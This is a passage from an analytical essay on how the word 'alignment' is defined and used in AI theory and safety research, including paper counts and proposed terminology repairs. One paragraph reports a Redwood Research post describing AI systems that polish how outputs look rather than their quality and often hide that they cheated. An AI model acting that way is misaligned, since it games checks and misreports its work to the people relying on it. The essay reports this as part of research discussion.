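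A local definition may be all that readers of a single theory paper need. Readers who see how Hanneke and colleagues define "alignment learnable" are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about superhuman agents. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which analyzes classifiers such as pneumonia detectors, defines two terms. *Internal alignment* means that training produces a model that does best on the developer's loss function. *External alignment* means that this model, combined with a rule for turning its predictions into decisions, maximizes the human's expected utility. A detector can be internally aligned but not externally aligned, for example if its loss and decision rule give equal weight to missed cases and false alarms while doctors consider missed cases much worse.

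Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that human values offer any stable target, but gives a reason to like such definitions. If people decide what they intended only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any harm misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later did great damage. The system would count as misaligned if people judged it by the outcome, even though it had done what everyone wanted at the time. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance. A reward function in a theorem meets that requirement, though it may still be a bad target.

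Theorems are also more informative than loose talk of "aligned" models because they limit how large the remaining error may be. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that a general-purpose model can reach "a fully aligned end state", since nobody can list all its possible uses. A theorem that bounds the suboptimality gap by $\varepsilon$ does not imply that the model reaches such a state.

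A paper's careful definition of "alignment" can't prevent confusion when readers see only the title and abstract, or when a survey gathers results that rest on different definitions. Gan and colleagues' survey, for example, uses the word in two senses, even though the papers it cites define it carefully.

Another defense is that methods for present models may carry over to stronger ones, as Ouyang and colleagues hoped. *Alignment is proven tractable* cites how well language models infer what people mean as an encouraging sign. For example, when a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, the model works out that it should send the child to the parents. This is evidence of progress, because safety researchers once worried that machines would follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous. The essay concludes that the problem is tractable, but not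 that anyone has solved it.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes AI systems whose outputs improve in appearance faster than in quality, especially on work that is hard to check. It reports that the systems also often fail to mention that they have cheated. Lang and colleagues modeled this gap between apparent and true value. A training method that raises apparent value could transfer perfectly to stronger systems, and the gap would transfer with it.

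Safety researchers never agreed on a definition of "alignment", so they can hardly accuse theorists of abandoning one. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Rob Bensinger, who considers "AI alignment" a good name for the whole technical side of getting good outcomes from AI and accepts "AGI existential safety" for the wider goal. He admits that his usage conflicts with Russell's "value alignment" and with Paul Christiano's "intent alignment", which covers only whether an AI is trying to do what a person wants. Other safety researchers object that defining alignment by good outcomes would let nearly everyone in AI claim to work on it.

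A commenter on Grietzer and Jha's essay defends the breadth of "alignment" by comparing it to "ethics". Someone who studies ethics may work on organ donation or on whether moral claims can be true, and the label is still informative. The comparison works for the name of a field, but papers on RLHF also routinely use "align" as a verb for one step a developer takes in building a product, and "ethics" has no corresponding verb.

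Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make a related argument for using "safety" broadly. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. They think tying safety to existential risk may drive away researchers who doubt that risk but have useful methods. Their findings are only weak evidence that the field is broad, because they searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" is bound to find work on noise.

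### Counting papers

Jha and colleagues give no survey, citation analysis or count of papers, and they discuss this as an objection to their argument. They answer that people have to know which concepts they are looking for before they can count them. They cite *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) as evidence that researchers on AI safety and on AI ethics form largely separate communities, but point out that separate communities could still have compatible aims. Their answer to the objection is right, but it leaves open how common each meaning is, which matters to anyone deciding whether the confusion is worth fixing.

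*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports the largest recent count. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It mainly studies how research treats racial harm (only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race), but it also sorts the safety papers by topic. One topic, *agent foundations*, covers mathematical work on idealized agents and their goals, and is the closest to the theory in the early MIRI agendas.

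| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations papers, from these shares | 6 | 8 |

Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", but the last row shows that the number of papers did not fall. Its share of safety research collapsed because the field grew. The handful of agent foundations papers made up a large share of a tiny field in 2020, but a negligible share by 2025. Its share of all accepted papers fell from about 0.09 percent to 0.04 percent, and with so few papers that decline could easily be chance.

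The labels also have limits. The models read only titles and abstracts. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper as a safety or ethics paper. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper, and much of that 85 percent could be chance. One author judged the cases where they disagreed, but no person checked for mistakes that both models made.

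The counts can't show whether theorists moved from the safety sense of "alignment" to the reward sense. The main reason is that learning-theory papers go into the general machine-learning class by default, and count as safety only if the abstract treats safety as at least an equal goal. The ten conferences also exclude the specialist meetings on learning theory.

They also depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition centered on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller used a broader one that includes robustness and explainability. On the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of their safety labels. In their first screening, Silva and Oduro placed 31 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller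 labeled as safety under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning.

There appears to be no published count of how often learning-theory abstracts use "alignment" in each sense. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) analyzes 172 papers on value alignment and finds their terminology inconsistent, but it examines the themes of that literature, not learning theory. A count would take fairly little work, because a random sample of about 400 abstracts would estimate the share of each sense to within five percentage points, if readers could agree on which sense an abstract uses.

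### The repairs, applied to one sentence

The previous section shortened Huang and colleagues' description of χPO to say that it is an offline alignment method that is provably robust to overoptimization. Applying the proposed repairs to this description shows what each would change.

"Alignment" could be replaced with a qualified term such as "preference alignment". Jha and colleagues suggest this term for a system whose *own* preferences are good, but papers on RLHF commonly use it for training a model on *people's* preferences. The term therefore helps a reader of an abstract only if the authors also say whose preferences they mean. Qualified terms help when the qualifier has one clear meaning, as "KL-regularized" does, or when the authors define them on the spot, as *Misaligned by Design* does.

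*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with *aimability*, which means getting a system to do what its makers or users intend, whether good or bad, and *goalcraft*, which means choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Neither term describes χPO well, because the method fits a policy to comparisons, and saying that these express anyone's intentions requires an assumption about the data.

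Naming what is aligned with what changes the sentence most:

χPO trains a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, which are assumed to have been generated by a reward function. With enough comparisons, the model's expected score under that function can come close to that of any policy the comparisons cover well.

This wording leaves the theorem and its proof unchanged. It is about three times as long and much less quotable, but it states the assumption that one reward generates the labels, so a reader can see that the guarantee offers no protection if labelers consistently prefer the wrong thing. It also replaces "robust", which could suggest safety under any conditions, with a condition about coverage.

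The repair would probably do more good in surveys and tutorials. In Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, for example, it would show that the loose definition of alignment describes a guarantee, while the technical one describes a procedure. Still, the benefit of this precision is modest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that such distinctions "do not in themselves yield practical methods for mitigating misalignment".

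Separate reviewer pools would not change the χPO sentence unless a reviewer objected to it. A reviewer from learning theory would check the proof and might not notice the word "alignment". A reviewer who works on takeover risk might ask what the result has to do with superhuman systems, and the authors could answer that they never claimed a connection. So for most theory about RLHF, the pools would mainly affect the papers' introductions.

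The proposed repairs could harm theory that kept the harder parts of the safety problem, because such papers need two kinds of reviewer. One kind checks the proof line by line, and the error in the early version of the prover–estimator debate theorem shows why this is necessary. The other kind judges whether honest arguments about important questions are likely to be stable enough for the theorem to apply. A conference that sorted its reviewers by their ideal of alignment would have to draw from more than one pool to review such a paper properly.
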